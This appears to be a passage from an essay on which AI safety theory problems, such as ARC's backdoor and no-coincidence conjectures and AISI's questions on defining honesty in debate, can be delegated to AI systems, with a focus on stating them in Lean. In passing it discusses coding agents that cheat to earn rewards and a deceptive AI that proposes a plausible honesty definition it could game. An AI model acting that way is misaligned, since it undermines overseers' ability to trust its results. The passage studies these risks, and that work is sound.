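ARC's backdoor conjecture, that some class of functions is defendable but not learnable, is ready to give to an AI system because every term has a published definition. UK AISI pointed theorists to this conjecture in May 2025, but its August list requires a "natural" class, so a person would have to judge whether the class in an AI system's answer was natural.

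A precisely stated problem can still be a poor one to give to an AI system. For example, a system told to prove the no-coincidence conjecture could not succeed if, as Neyman suspects, no proof exists.

The request for a definition of honesty is not ready to give to AI systems. For example, an honest debater could be defined as one that never says anything it believes to be false, but a debater that never answers would meet that definition. AI systems could help by searching for counterexamples like this one, as the breaker does in ARC's contest, while a person who knows the safety argument decides which definition to keep.

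| Kind of problem | Listed example | Job for an AI system | Job for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise conjecture | Find a class that is defendable but not learnable | Try to prove it and to refute it | Check the formal statement, and judge whether the class is natural |
| Missing definition | Define honesty for debaters | Find absurd cases that meet a proposed definition | Choose the definition |
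| Open-ended question | Find good protocols for training a prover | Run experiments once there is a score | Decide what makes a protocol good |

An author could also give every precisely stated problem to an AI system before publishing it. A trivial solution would expose a mistake in the wording, like the one that made ARC discard its first version of the no-coincidence conjecture. If the system really solved the problem, the author would not need to publish it.

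This would also be fairer to the people who read the list. After two groups used AI to reach nearly the same result in quantum cryptography, the theorist Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". A doctoral student could spend a year on one of AISI's precise questions, only for someone with an AI subscription to solve it first. The list could at least include which models people have already tried on each problem, and when.

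In June 2026 Winer still thought ARC's estimation problems were well suited to academics, because each could work on a kind of computation they already understood. One academic might extend the work on simple networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and another might study a system from physics. That may still be a good way to involve people, since ARC was learning something new from each case. But what they notice along the way would be a stronger reason to recruit them than the finished algorithm.

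### Publishing problems in Lean

If an author states a conjecture in Lean, anyone can submit a proof and a computer can check it. Computer checking would not have helped with ARC's ELK contest, which had no formal question, but it would help AISI a great deal if hundreds of people sent in machine-written proofs about debate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 AI-generated papers in theoretical computer science alone. OpenAI warns that some of its results without Lean proofs "could have issues", and few people have time to read all the papers.

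Neither ARC nor AISI seems to have published its problem list in Lean, though Irving was interested in the idea early. He invited Lean users to AISI's 2025 conference partly because they could formalise mathematical results about safety.

Formalizing the background often takes the most work. Before anyone can state a theorem about a debate protocol, someone has to define the protocol, the judge and the debaters' computing limits in Lean. Work at Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving and other AISI researchers founded, shows how much effort formalization can take. Singular learning theory depends on a theorem called resolution of singularities, which gives a way to replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one. A Resolution researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for proving this known theorem in Lean, then left one agent to coordinate the others that carried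 it out.

According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, the agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week. The estimated cost was $135,000, roughly half of what ARC paid out in its main round of ELK prizes. Resolution has already used the new library to extend parts of singular learning theory, which AISI had wanted theorists to apply to exploration hacking. A funder could pay for such libraries without knowing which listed problems they will help solve.

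Formalisation would also have exposed the error in the prover-estimator preprint, since nobody could have completed a Lean proof of the main theorem without dealing with it.

### Who checks the statement

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions match what the author meant. This was a small problem for the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. The proof has 17 million lines, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it using several proof-checkers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can accept a proof like this without following it because they have agreed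 for generations on what the hypothesis means.

Nobody has that kind of experience with AISI's definitions, and they can go wrong. For example, Lean would accept both the early definition of stability and the corrected one, and a computer can't determine which assumption a developer could defend in a safety case.

Each formal statement should probably be approved by someone who knows which step in the safety case it is meant to support, and by a second person who reads Lean well and did not write the statement. They could also publish test cases. For stability, a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right should have a ρ of 1,000. For the no-coincidence conjecture, the checking program should accept the circuit that flips every bit. Writing the conjecture in Lean would also have settled what its 99% refers to, which a reader had to ask ARC about.

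Someone also has to interpret the answer. Checking in Lean could not determine whether OpenAI's counterexample exploited a loophole or revealed a real obstacle. ARC's researchers had to study it until they were confident that it revealed a real obstacle and did not affect their weaker conjectures. They posted a short AI-generated summary instead of writing up the full argument, and GPT-6 Astra can readily reconstruct a counterexample from that summary.

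### Which work is safe to delegate

In May 2025, UK AISI expected AI to do much of the work of aligning later systems, but did not say which subproblems developers could safely hand over to it. AISI wanted research to identify these subproblems and increase their number. It suggested studying, among other things, how well AI systems behave on long tasks and how coding agents cheat to earn rewards. It also warned that honesty would not be enough, because an AI researcher could be "honest but wrong".

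Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is most dangerous where people judge the results and may miss errors, and safer where an objective test decides. This could serve as a first rule for choosing which problems to give to AI systems. Theorems stated in Lean have such a test. If people write the statement, even a deceptive AI system could not get a false proof past a sound checker.

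Developers can now leave some proofs to an AI system they don't trust. This weakens one of MIRI's reasons for choosing its problems in 2014, which was that nobody could safely leave them to later AI systems. Developers would take a much greater risk if they let the system choose the definition of honesty, because it could propose one that sounds reasonable but that a deceptive system would meet.

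In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that AI systems increasingly automate ARC's technical work and that ARC is hiring someone to speed this up. But he thinks AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop", work that looks good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them. If he is right, the 11 requests for definitions on AISI's complexity-theory page will need human theorists for longer than the nine precise problems will.
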